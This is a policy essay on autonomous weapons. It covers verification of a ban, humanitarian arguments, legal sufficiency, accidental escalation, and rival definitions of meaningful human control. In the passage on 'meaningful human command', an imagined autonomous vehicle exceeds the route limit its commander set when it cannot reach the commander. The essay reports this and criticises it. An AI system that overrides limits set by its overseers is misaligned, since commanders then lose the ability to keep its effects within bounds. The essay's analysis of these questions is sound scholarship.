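Suppose the gain from cheating is 100 and the penalty if caught is 300, in arbitrary units. If the chance of detection is one in five, the expected penalty is 60, so cheating is still worthwhile. If the chance is one in two, the expected penalty is 150, which is more than the gain. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance is one in three. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation, but they do need to catch a reasonable share.

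This calculation assumes the violator keeps the gain even when caught. If inspectors find the weapons before a war and the violator has to give them up, the threshold falls from one in three to one in four. But a government that expects to fight for its survival may value the gain so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it. Penalties are also much harder to impose on a major power.

Suspicion alone can make a treaty fail. Altmann points out that if states cannot check whether others are complying, even those that meant to comply have a motive to keep some weapons in secret.

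### Why software is hard to inspect

A ban would be hard to verify because autonomy may be only a matter of software, which inspectors cannot see the way they can see a missile silo or an aircraft's bomb bay. Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone could not attack autonomously. Armed forces would regard an inspection of their control software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could install another version after the inspectors left.

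A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, but around 40 countries already own armed uncrewed aircraft and are unlikely to give them up. Governments have instead tried to restrict hardware. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop's proceedings, explains that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, and that the United States has focused on controlling semiconductor exports, including those to Russia. Yet Grey and Segerie report that Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, tracks targets with a computing module made by the American company Nvidia. Such parts are hard to keep from armies because they have many civilian uses.

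The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control of AI weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but it also recommended looking for ways to verify future agreements. Altmann, who quotes the commission, adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting treaties they disliked for other reasons. He was struck by how little verification had featured in the debate on autonomous weapons. Better inspections might therefore change fewer votes than the commission's conclusion suggests.

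### Checking attacks afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to check attacks after they happen. Altmann's version works as follows:

1. A treaty requires an accountable human to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon.
2. A recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. Another recorder, on the weapon, stores the time and type of each attack.
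3. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
4. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its hash to the weapon, as evidence that the link was working.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes, while the armed forces keep the records.
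6. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the inspectors ask for some of them, either at random or because they suspect a violation. They compute the hashes again and check that they match.

The scheme would be cheap because armed forces already record their remote attacks, and the records should be very difficult to falsify afterwards. It works less well for unrecorded attacks. For these, Altmann suggests looking for other signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm too large to have had a plausible number of operators. He accepts that researchers still have to study how states might cheat. A record can also show that someone pressed a button without showing that they thought about the attack.

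Two further problems seem harder to fix. First, checks after an attack cannot stop a state from keeping autonomous software ready for the day a war starts. Second, the scheme treats an attack without a working link as a violation, so it would forbid a weapon from attacking on its own after jamming cuts the link. A government that wants autonomy for that purpose has no reason to accept the scheme, however well it works.

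The scheme also fits Altmann's treaty better than the ICRC's two-tier treaty, which would allow some attacks without human approval. To check those attacks, inspectors would need to know the weapon's target profile and the limits its user had set. In principle, armed forces could hash those settings at launch in the same way.

Other methods involve inspecting the inside of the weapon. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes checking which subsystems an AI chip controls, protecting approved software with hashes and anti-tamper techniques, and monitoring a system's electromagnetic emissions. These methods address the problem of software being updated after the inspectors leave, but they require much more access than Altmann's scheme.

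The scientists Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and national intelligence would reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat. A country would then gain little from a violation small enough to hide. This is plausible if cheating requires new factories and bases, but much less so if a country can legally build ten thousand remotely piloted drones and convert them with a software update.

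### What earlier bans suggest

Advocates reply that states have banned weapons before without solving every verification problem. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) uses earlier treaties as models for a new one. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without an inspection system, before armies had put them into general use. Advocates can also cite the success of the landmine treaty.

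The treaties banning blinding lasers and landmines rely more on shame than on inspectors, and shaming a government requires evidence that it broke the rules. Doctors can recognise eyes damaged by a laser, and people can find mines left in the ground, but a crater looks the same whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. Blinding lasers were also a narrow class of weapon that armies could do without, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

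*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 per cent of which had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. This record shows that states often sign agreements that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that they keep them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them.

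Wan and colleagues nevertheless favour a treaty outside the CCW, like the one on cluster munitions. A group of states began work on that treaty in 2007, set a deadline and allowed votes, so no government had a veto. More than 100 states have joined. The United States, Russia and China have not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. The researchers argue that the treaty still damages the reputation of countries that use these weapons.

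Recent events give opponents some support. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report from March, mentions that European states have been withdrawing from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. They had accepted that ban when war seemed remote. Singapore's delegation argued in September 2026 that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states most able to develop and operate autonomous weapons.

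The rivalry argument is weaker against a partial ban than a total one. If a treaty allowed autonomous missile defence and attacks on tanks, armies would have less to gain by cheating. Whether that would be enough to make them comply depends largely on how useful autonomous weapons become against infantry, the use the ICRC most wants to prohibit.

### Would machines spare civilians?

If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, a country would have a humanitarian reason to use them even if no other country did. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army helped to fund, made the best-known version of this argument. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues that war crimes persist because soldiers want revenge for their losses, learn to see the enemy as less than human, receive unclear orders, are young and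 badly trained, or sometimes enjoy killing.

Arkin argued that machines need not share these failings. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier who suspects a bomb may shoot first because waiting could kill him, whereas a robot can wait until the threat is confirmed because its destruction costs only money. Nor will a robot take revenge for a dead friend. He added that machines may eventually have better sensors than people and combine information faster, and that a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes.

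Arkin also thought that machines could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore information that contradicts what they expect. He cited the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, apparently for this reason. A machine would not have panicked, but it might still have fired if its target profile had been badly designed, since an aircraft approaching a warship in a combat zone can match a simple profile for an attacker.

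Arkin's test is whether robots can follow international humanitarian law better than human soldiers while performing the mission at least as well. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes the standard as doing better than the average soldier, and reports that Arkin based his view of how soldiers behave mainly on a US Army medical survey from the Iraq War. Arkin wrote that if robots pass the test, there may even be a moral duty to use them. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had made a similar argument for using precision-guided bombs in cities.

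The lack of fear is a real advantage, but soldiers can be kept away from the checkpoint without giving up human judgement. A remotely controlled robot can wait just as long before firing, because its operator is safe somewhere else. Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with a remote operator who has the same sensors, which makes the case for autonomy much narrower. Arkin could reply that drone crews still make bad decisions, and he cited press reports that blamed them for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Stress, boredom and false expectations do affect people far from the battlefield.

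Removing emotion also has drawbacks. Anger leads some soldiers to commit atrocities, but some also refuse to do so because they feel pity. A robot that feels neither will do whatever its software and its orders allow. Arkin acknowledged that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse an order.

Arkin was also cautious about where robots could pass his test. He described his software as a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation, and he called recognising targets and recognising soldiers who can no longer fight profound unsolved problems. In a later article, he limited the weapons to intense wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of Korea's demilitarised zone. The army survey, however, came from Iraq, where soldiers were fighting insurgents among civilians, a kind of war for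 which Arkin did not expect robots to be ready soon.

Arkin is only partly an opponent of a ban, although people often cite him as one. He called a ban premature and probably unenforceable, but said he was not averse to one in principle. He also supported the moratorium that Christof Heyns proposed in 2013, under which states would wait until the technology met international standards. On this view, whoever wants to use the weapons has to prove that they are safe enough. A government that cites Arkin while fielding them without that proof ignores the condition he set for their use.

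### The American paper on humanitarian benefits

The United States paper of 2018 relies on existing military technology instead of future robots. It lists five ways in which autonomy-related technology could protect civilians:

- Weapons can destroy or deactivate themselves. Some anti-aircraft shells, for example, explode in the air so that they don't fall on people below.
- AI can search hours of surveillance video and make commanders more aware of civilians.
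- Software can estimate an attack's likely effects in minutes instead of hours or days.
- Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate, so that armies need fewer of them or can use smaller warheads.
- Robots and defensive systems can reduce the need for soldiers to return fire immediately.

The paper's best example concerns accuracy. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. People who lived near the bridge would have been better off if the aircraft had used laser-guided bombs from the start.

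Under the functional definition, a laser-guided bomb aimed at a bridge is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. Software that searches video or estimates damage is not one either. Only a few of the paper's examples clearly qualify, such as the land-based version of the Phalanx gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and a bomb whose submunitions detect and attack armoured vehicles. The paper provides good evidence that precision and better information can save lives, and good reason to draft any treaty carefully. But it offers almost no evidence about weapons that search for people, the weapons most advocates want to prohibit.

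The benefits are not automatic either. The paper cited Project Maven, an American effort to analyse surveillance video with AI, as a way to make commanders more aware of civilians. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, where Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues, citing an investigation by *Military Times*, report that the likely cause was out-of-date information in the Maven system, which still classified the school as a military compound. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, and one disaster cannot show whether such software saves lives overall. But it does show that searching outdated data more quickly can also speed up targeting mistakes.

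### What evidence would be needed?

To support the humanitarian claim, an army would have to compare autonomous weapons with the best alternative, which is usually a remotely operated weapon with the same sensors. Both weapons would have to attack the same kinds of target under the same conditions, including bad weather, enemy deception and attempts to surrender. The army would have to count civilian deaths per military objective achieved, because a weapon that never fires kills no civilians. Outsiders would also have to be able to check the results. Neither Arkin nor the American paper provides such a comparison.

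Armies could collect some of this evidence without letting the weapons fire. They could run the targeting software during ordinary operations, record what it would have attacked, and compare the results with human operators' decisions and with what investigators later found. This would miss some effects of real use but would be far better than simulation alone.

Showing that autonomous weapons make every strike safer would not answer the advocates' concern that cheap weapons could lead to more attacks. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks that kill an average of two civilians each. Autonomous weapons halve the deaths per attack, but they are so cheap that the army carries out 300 attacks. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300.

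### Is existing law enough?

Many opponents say a new treaty is unnecessary whatever the evidence shows, because international humanitarian law already prohibits any autonomous attack that violates it. If an attack respects distinction, proportionality and precautions, they find it hard to see why the weapon's method of choosing a target should make it illegal. Arkin took a similar view in 2013, when he wrote that existing law appeared adequate at first glance and that humans must always bear responsibility for these weapons.

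Le Poidevin reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient. Israel made the same claim in a 2024 submission to the UN, which called existing law "a sufficient legal framework for any future use" of lethal autonomous weapons in armed conflict.

Three opponents of a ban spoke at a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, and their positions differed somewhat, according to a machine-generated transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Russia, which in October 2025 had confirmed its interest in discussing military AI (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2025), said that existing law applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that the weapons have great advantages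 and can significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, but gave no evidence.

The United States said that states needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when modified weapons need a new review. It also wanted governments to exchange information voluntarily about how they follow the law. It did not repeat the claim that existing law is enough, and India did not make that claim outright either. India's delegation warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and said that states face different security situations. These reasons are closer to the rivalry argument than to a legal one.

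The legal argument depends on everyone being able to tell which attacks comply with the law. Suppose one country lets a weapon search a square kilometre of desert for twenty minutes, while another lets the same weapon search a province for a day. Both could say that they had taken all feasible precautions, because the existing rules set no maximum area or duration and each government reviews its own weapons. Austria's delegation warned in September that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. The United States concedes part of this point by asking for more work on how the rules apply, although clarifying them does not require a treaty.

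Le Poidevin also reported an argument about accountability described by Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the talks. International humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, and some governments think new rules are needed to close the resulting gap. Opponents can answer that placing obligations only on states and individuals is a strength, because nobody can use the machine as an excuse. But that answer does not help in Sparrow's harder case, in which nobody was reckless.

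During the talks in March 2026, the ICRC said that the experts' text should clarify how existing rules apply and add specific measures, instead of only restating the law, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. By August the ICRC was urging states to begin negotiating a binding instrument. Precedent supports this position. States banned blinding lasers although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and they banned anti-personnel mines although it already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. A specific rule is easier to apply than a general principle, and a violation is easier to condemn. But a specific rule also forbids some attacks that the general principle would allow, and opponents can reasonably ask what civilians gain in return.

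### What if both sides have fast weapons?

Existing law also offers little protection against one danger of relying on machines for their speed, which is that two navies' machines could start a war. International humanitarian law governs how people fight a war and does not cover how to keep machines from starting one.

Suppose two rival fleets are in a narrow strait during a crisis. One fleet's system fires at any ship that aims a targeting radar at it. The other's turns on its targeting radars when an armed drone comes within ten kilometres. A drone strays off course, the radars come on, the first fleet's system fires, and the second fleet's system detects the launch and fires back. Both systems have worked as designed, and the fleets are at war before either admiral has understood the first alarm. Neither navy could have found the problem by testing its own system, because it arises from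 how the two systems interact, and neither would show the other its software.

Grey and Segerie compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped push some American shares down to one cent. The shares recovered within minutes, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. Grey and Segerie also recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. His judgement was useful because the procedure gave him time to make it.

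Opponents can reasonably reply that people also start fights by accident, as the *Vincennes* case shows, and that frightened people may do so more readily than machines. A navy could let an uncrewed ship absorb the first shot while commanders find out what happened, which it could not decently ask of a crew. It could also restrict automatic fire to incoming missiles, since shooting one down rarely starts a war.

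Both precautions would make an accident less likely, but the first gives up the speed that was supposed to justify autonomy, and the second keeps it only for defence. A navy that takes either precaution may also worry that its rival won't. Altmann concludes that even countries that cared only about their own security would be safer if they limited these weapons together. Stock exchanges now automatically halt trading for every trader at once when prices fall too fast, but two hostile fleets have no authority above them to impose a halt, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

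## How does each side's reasoning produce its own meaning of human control?

Nearly everyone who wants human control over weapons wants it as a way to secure something else, such as respect for the victim, someone to hold responsible, fewer dead civilians or a weapon that operates as ordered. Each purpose requires a person to know and do different things, so each leads to a different definition of control.

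When the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading through the UN talks, the American researchers Horowitz and Scharre (2015) asked in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* what people wanted from it. They found three concerns: that nobody might be accountable for a machine's mistakes, that people might give up moral responsibility for killing, and that armed forces might field weapons they could not control. They wrote in Just Security that any definition ought to address all three, which is difficult because a definition that fully answers one concern may do little about another.

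### A person who decides to kill

Someone who objects to death by algorithm wants a human to decide on each killing, so control must mean that a person considers the particular target and chooses to attack it. A supervisor who could have stopped the weapon but didn't has not made that choice, and neither has the programmer who wrote the target profile.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) observes in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that advocates of a ban favour a definition under which an informed person approves each action, because it essentially permits only semi-autonomous weapons. She quotes Thomas Nash, then director of the British campaign group Article 36, who came close to this definition in 2014 when he told the UN talks that control could require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". She also quotes Mark Gubrud, who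 said that people who programmed a weapon and are satisfied with its decisions are still not controlling it when it makes them.

On this definition, no autonomous weapon is under human control, so a treaty that required control would ban all of them, or at least those that kill people.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons, proposed a stricter test in 2014. It would require a commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area, to think actively about the target with enough time to deliberate, and to be able to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have attacked without a perfect, current view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can stop a rock after throwing it.

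This is a good objection to the committee's list, but not to the dignity definition. A man who throws a rock at an enemy can't stop it, but he chose whom to throw it at. Being able to stop an attack protects people who wander into its path, so this condition comes from concern for civilians, not from dignity.

Campaigners usually want human control for several reasons at once. In their 2016 memo *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic define meaningful human control as control over selecting and engaging targets. They argue that such control would protect the dignity of human life, help armed forces comply with the law, and promote accountability. A definition that serves all three purposes must be at least as strict as the most demanding one requires. This partly explains why campaigners ask for more than the ICRC does.

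### Someone to answer for the result

If the purpose of human control is accountability, the person responsible must have been able to foresee what the weapon would do and free not to use it, because otherwise it would be unfair to punish her. Control then means an informed decision to use the weapon. She can make that decision before the weapon finds its target, so she does not have to choose each victim.

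Horowitz and Scharre's own definition is mostly of this kind. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. It also requires that designers have tested the weapon and that the armed forces have trained its operators. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published their paper, told the UN talks that these requirements described how people control existing weapons, and that CNAS was not saying whether states should adopt the concept.

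Horowitz and Scharre thought that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, although everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. They asked only whether the pilot had enough information to decide. That doesn't answer Sparrow's question about blame when the information is wrong, because a pilot could be fully in control in Horowitz and Scharre's sense and it could still be unfair to punish them.

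Human Rights Watch said a duty of control would avoid the responsibility gap. Crootof disagrees, because international criminal law punishes only wilful acts. If a well-tested weapon did something unexpected and terrible, investigators could identify who was in control, but nobody would have committed a crime. Crootof would make the state pay in such cases through a system of "war torts".

An advocate could reply that if the weapon surprised its operator, the operator did not really control it. That would close the gap, but no weapon capable of surprising its user could meet this standard. Testing makes surprises rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the standard comes close to a ban on software that learns.

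Pursuing accountability alone is also risky, because an army can satisfy it on paper by naming a responsible officer. Crootof warns that a badly trained person who presses a button whenever a red light goes on is a rubber stamp, and probably a legal and moral scapegoat too.

### Effects that stay within limits

A definition of human control that only guarantees a trial after a strike does little for a family living near a battlefield. To protect them, control has to mean that the weapon's user can predict what it might hit and keep it away from civilians. If the limits on the weapon are tight enough, nobody has to approve each strike.

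The group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" with something like this in mind. Article 36's *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) listed three requirements:

- The operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for attacking any particular object, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects.
- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
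- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) applied the idea to an existing German artillery weapon, the SMArt 155. A commander decides where the weapon will search. Its sensors then look for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon attacks the first object that matches. The commander can't influence which object that will be, and it could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Controlling this weapon means choosing a good target profile, a small area and a short time.

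A weapon that searches a larger area for longer will encounter more civilian lorries that match its target profile. Suppose one such lorry enters each square kilometre every two hours. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for twenty minutes will encounter a matching civilian lorry in about one attack in six. A weapon that searches a hundred square kilometres for a day will encounter 1,200 on average. A commander could plausibly check the area beforehand only in the first case, even though the weapon and its software are the same in both.

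Article 36 (2016) made the same point in general terms. In equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer duration reduces predictability and therefore control. But the sea is simpler than the land. If one matching civilian vessel enters each square kilometre every thousand hours, a weapon could search a hundred square kilometres for an hour and encounter one in only a tenth of its attacks.

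By 2016 the group had expanded its list to four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the context. People must judge and act in time, and be able to intervene later. Finally, the commander must be accountable, and so must those who produce and maintain the weapon.

Article 36 wanted human control over "individual attacks" because international humanitarian law requires people to make legal judgements about each attack but does not define how large an attack can be. One attack may include several strikes, such as those on a group of armoured vehicles in a small area that the commander knows well. If the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about their surroundings, and at some point it becomes unreasonable to call the strikes a single attack. Article 36 feared that autonomous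 weapons would encourage armies to broaden the term until one legal judgement covered a whole operation. It therefore argued that a machine should not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

The ICRC defines control similarly. At an online meeting of the expert group in May 2025, it said that someone must control the weapon's effects but need not physically direct the weapon at all times. Varella (2025) recorded this statement in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

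Protecting civilians and respecting dignity can require different kinds of human control. An autonomous weapon that kills soldiers in an isolated desert trench may have well-limited effects, but it fails the definition based on dignity because nobody chose the men it kills. A drone pilot may study one man carefully before deciding to kill him, but the attack fails the definition based on protecting civilians if the bomb destroys the whole street.

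### What the commander intended

A commander who orders an attack on an enemy radar wants the weapon to destroy that kind of radar, keep going if the communications link fails, and leave friendly radars alone. For this purpose, control means the weapon reliably carries out the commander's intention. No one has to steer it, and a machine may follow the intention more closely than a tired operator would.

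American policy reflects this view. Since 2012 the Department of Defense has required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The appropriate level varies with the weapon and its use, and the policy does not require a person to approve each strike.

In a second 2018 working paper, on human-machine interaction, the United States explained why it preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator may have complete control of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, pressing the button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. For the United States, the important question was whether the machine helps commanders and operators carry out their intentions.

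In 2013, Article 36 used almost the same example that the United States later used, of a person pressing a button without thinking. Both agreed that such a person adds nothing, but Article 36 concluded that human control must be meaningful, while the United States concluded that control was the wrong thing to require.

What a government has promised depends on whether it uses the word "judgement" or "control". South Africa argued in May 2025 that judgement means deciding when and under what conditions to use a weapon, while control means overseeing it throughout the targeting process. A commander can therefore exercise good judgement before launch and have no control afterwards. Mexico wanted both, because someone must evaluate the weapon in its context and be able to intervene if the situation changes. The United States accepts that control is one way to comply with the law but says it is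 not the only way.

The American and ICRC definitions give the same result for many weapons, since both allow a person to set limits in advance and let the machine choose among targets. They differ when the commander's intentions are very broad. If a commander orders a weapon to search an entire province for enemy lorries and it does so, it has carried out the commander's intention. But it would fail the ICRC's test, because nobody could have foreseen everything it might meet. The United States would still require the attack to comply with international humanitarian law, and the dispute would then be about whether it did.

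The United Kingdom chose the word "involvement", which is looser than "judgment" or "control". According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a reaction by British campaigners, the government recognised in its defence AI strategy that systems are unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaigners complained that this lacked detail, and a person can be involved in an attack without deciding much. In May 2025 the British delegation was more specific, saying that people must be able to make informed judgements about using the weapon and to control its effects, because otherwise they could not comply with the law.

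Russia accepts the word "control" but lets each government decide what it requires. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegation called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, and said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. In 2025 Russia had listed some of these forms and methods, including limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as testing and deactivation. The list looks a lot like the ICRC's, but under Russia's approach no one else can say whether a state's limits are tight enough. The approach seems to exclude only weapons with no limits at all, and Article 36 thought in 2013 that no state was likely to defend those anyway.

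### Should command replace control?

Some researchers who share the military purpose would drop the word "control" as well. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that armed forces should treat autonomous machines more like subordinates. They build on mission command, a philosophy many Western armies use. A commander explains what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates work out how. "Meaningful human command" would apply this to machines, which would act on their own within the commander's intent.

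Hepworth and colleagues take meaningful human control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that this depends on communications an enemy can disrupt, and that it gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Building an autonomous machine and then restricting its autonomy to meet a control requirement also seems paradoxical to them. The philosopher Kate Devitt had already used "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, in which a commander would specify beforehand what a machine may do in a range of situations. She based it on the directives that patients write in advance about their medical care.

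Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imaginary uncrewed vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When a fallen tree blocks the way, the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to message the commander but has no connection, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander later notes that it exceeded its limit and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a good example of mission command.

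Exceeding a limit to achieve the mission may well be the right decision for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. If a commander had limited the weapon to twenty minutes or one square kilometre to keep it away from a village, and it exceeded that limit to achieve its mission, it would have failed in exactly the way the ICRC fears. A human subordinate may also exceed orders, but he can recognise reasons that the commander forgot to mention, and a court can try him if he was wrong. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines.

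Their proposal is also less different from control than its name suggests. Article 36 wrote in 2016 that control can be understood as a way of achieving the commander's intent, and the group did not require constant intervention. The proposal's new element is the freedom to depart from instructions. Hepworth and colleagues argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon. They would ensure accountability at the level of the military unit. That could help an army correct its mistakes, but a criminal court would still need to find an individual who was at fault.

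### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried in 2018 to say what control is without tying it to a particular moment or to a person at a screen. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, explain that they adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions for human control over a machine:

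- **Tracking:** the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

An anti-vehicle mine can satisfy tracing but fail tracking. Suppose an officer buries one in a road. The mine satisfies tracing because she knows that any heavy vehicle will set it off and accepts responsibility for the result. It still fails tracking because it will explode under an ambulance as well as a tank, even though she has good reason to spare the ambulance.

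Conversely, a drone might learn from millions of examples to attack tanks, spare ambulances and stop when a crew surrenders, and so track its users' reasons well. It would still fail tracing if its designers couldn't explain how it reaches these decisions, its commander had barely read the manual, and nobody involved understood it well enough to accept responsibility.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, so an autonomous weapon could in principle satisfy both. The theory therefore supports advocates of a ban less than its frequent use of the phrase "meaningful human control" might suggest. But it also sets a standard that opponents would find hard to meet, because a weapon that tracks moral reasons would have to respond to a surrender, or to the arrival of a school bus, roughly as a conscientious person would. The theory also doesn't specify whose reasons count. A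 weapon might respond perfectly to the wishes of a commander who doesn't care about civilians, which wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants control in order to protect them.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | Purpose | Who controls | What they control | When | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Human deliberation and the safety of bystanders | A commander or operator | Each attack | Up to and during the attack | The person cannot deliberate or cannot stop the attack |
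| Human Rights Watch | Dignity, legality and accountability | The person using the weapon | The selection and engagement of targets | At the time of the attack | The machine chooses, or the person decided too long before |
| Article 36 | Human legal judgement about each attack | Those who plan and decide on the attack | Target profile, area and duration | Before each attack, with later intervention if needed | One judgement covers more than anyone could assess |
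| Horowitz and Scharre | Accountability, moral responsibility and safety | Operators, with help from designers and trainers | The decision to use the weapon | From design to launch | The decision is uninformed, or the weapon is poorly tested |
| ICRC | Protection of civilians and of soldiers who can no longer fight | The user | The weapon's effects | Before and during use | The user cannot foresee or limit the effects |
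| United States | Lawful execution of the commander's intention | Commanders and operators | The decision to use force | Varies with the weapon and its use | The weapon attacks something that they did not intend |
| United Kingdom | Compliance with the law | People throughout the weapon's life | The weapon's use and effects | Varies with the context | No one can judge the use or control the effects |
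| Russia | Compliance with the law | Whoever the state chooses | Whatever the state chooses | Whenever the state chooses | No common test |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Military effectiveness with accountability | The commander | The mission's purpose and limits | Mostly before the mission | The machine acts against the commander's intent |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Moral responsibility | Designers and users | The reasons to which the machine responds | From design to use | Tracking or tracing is missing |

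### Do purposes explain the definitions, or do weapons?

The definitions of human control reflect their purposes fairly well, but they don't divide neatly between advocates and opponents. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want a treaty, and Australia has resisted one, yet on timing the ICRC is closer to Australia. In May 2025, the ICRC and Australia both said that people need not control the weapon directly while it selects and attacks its targets. Human Rights Watch insisted at the same meeting that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before.

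The purpose of control also determines whether it should be a separate legal duty. If control is only a way to comply with international humanitarian law, a lawful attack needs no further justification. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States all said in 2025 that existing law contains no separate requirement of human control. If the purpose is dignity, a lawful attack can still be wrong, and control has to be an additional rule. Horowitz and Scharre called this the maximalist position and asked what problem an additional rule would solve that existing rules could not. People who care about dignity can answer that question, unlike those who care only about compliance.

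A more cynical explanation is that governments choose definitions to suit the weapons they have or want. Article 36's study of British policy in 2013 gives this some support. A defence minister, Lord Astor, told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The note said that letting the aircraft fire using its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Another ministerial promise, to keep people involved in decisions to attack, covered only "offensive" systems, which left room for automatic missile defence.

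The note shows that a promise of "human control" gave parliament very little information about which weapons the promise excluded. The minister may still have been sincere, because a government can consider a weapon legal and decide not to build it.

The positions governments took in 2025 are mixed evidence that their weapons shape their views on human control. Israel, Russia and the United States, which all have advanced weapons programmes, opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the compromise in the expert group's draft. But Germany and the United Kingdom, which also have such programmes, supported it. Weapons seem to explain more about what governments mean by the phrase once they have accepted it. Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages its targets, which is exactly how the SMArt 155 works. Austria, by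 contrast, said that control is always needed in both the development and the engagement of a weapon. But Brazil, which favours a treaty, agreed with Germany that direct control is not always necessary, so a government can take this view without having a weapon to protect.

It is also hard to tell whether a government's definition of control determines its choice of weapons or the reverse. A government that values speed will probably both buy fast weapons and define control in a way that allows them. Better evidence would come from a government that accepted a definition and then gave up a useful weapon because of it. Many states that joined the landmine treaty had to destroy mines they already owned, but they could manage without them. No comparable test exists yet for autonomous weapons.

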